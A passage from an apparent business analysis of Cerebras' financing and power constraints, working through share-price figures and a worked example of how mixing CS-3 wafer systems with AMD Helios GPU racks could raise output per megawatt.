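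That may not be enough. At the earlier estimate of more than $20 million per megawatt of wafers, filling 700 megawatts would cost about $14 billion. The actual cost should be lower, because Cerebras gets its own systems at cost, some of the power goes to cooling, and its largest customer will reimburse part of the construction. Even so, the estimate helps explain why Feldman told analysts in November that Cerebras was evaluating its financing options, though Wheatley doesn't report which ones.

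Selling new shares had become an expensive way to raise money by then. At the close on 30 November, the stock was about 46% below its May offering price of $185, and the company was worth about $24.2 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). Raising $2 billion at that price would have required issuing about 8% more shares, nearly twice as many as at the offering price. The shares rose about 26% the next day on the Nvidia announcement, compared with nearly 5% on the AMD announcement in July. By raising the share price, the Nvidia deal may make it easier for Cerebras to pay for AMD's racks, though it also gives AMD a rival inside Cerebras' cloud.

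### How much could Helios help?

If power is what Cerebras lacks, then more tokens per megawatt are worth as much as more megawatts.

Take a data center with 10 megawatts for computing. At 25 kW each, it can run 400 CS-3s. If Cerebras instead gives 45% of the power to Helios, it can run 220 CS-3s and 18 Helios racks. The table sets the output of the all-wafer version at 1 and assumes that the fivefold claim holds:

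| What is running | CS-3s | Helios racks | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers only | 400 | 0 | 1 |
| Space reserved for Helios, racks not yet running | 220 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Both | 220 | 18 | 5 |

With both machines running, the site would produce as much output as wafers drawing 50 megawatts. Cerebras could get that output without finding and leasing more space or waiting for a grid connection, either of which can take years.

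None of this happens until the GPUs in the Helios racks are installed, connected and powered. Until then, the wafers have to keep processing prompts themselves. If Cerebras holds space for late racks, the site produces only a little over half of what it could have produced with wafers alone.

The wait could still be worthwhile. Each month of waiting would lose 0.45 of a normal month's output, but each month with both machines running would add four months' worth, enough to make up for almost nine months of waiting. If the gain were only 1.5 times, a month of running both would make up for about one month of waiting, and Cerebras would do better to fill the space with wafers.

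If Cerebras filled the site with CS-3s now and added Helios later, it would have to free up power by switching off 180 CS-3s or moving them to another site with power available. New buildings are easier, because Cerebras can plan for both machines from the start. Much of its contracted capacity isn't due until 2027, when AMD expects to be making Helios in larger numbers, so the timing could suit both companies.

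Cerebras's reference design puts the GPUs and the wafers in the same place, on one network, so Cerebras can't get around the problem by using GPUs already running elsewhere. Older Instinct GPUs could be used until Helios arrives, as they may have been in November, but they also need space and power in the same buildings.
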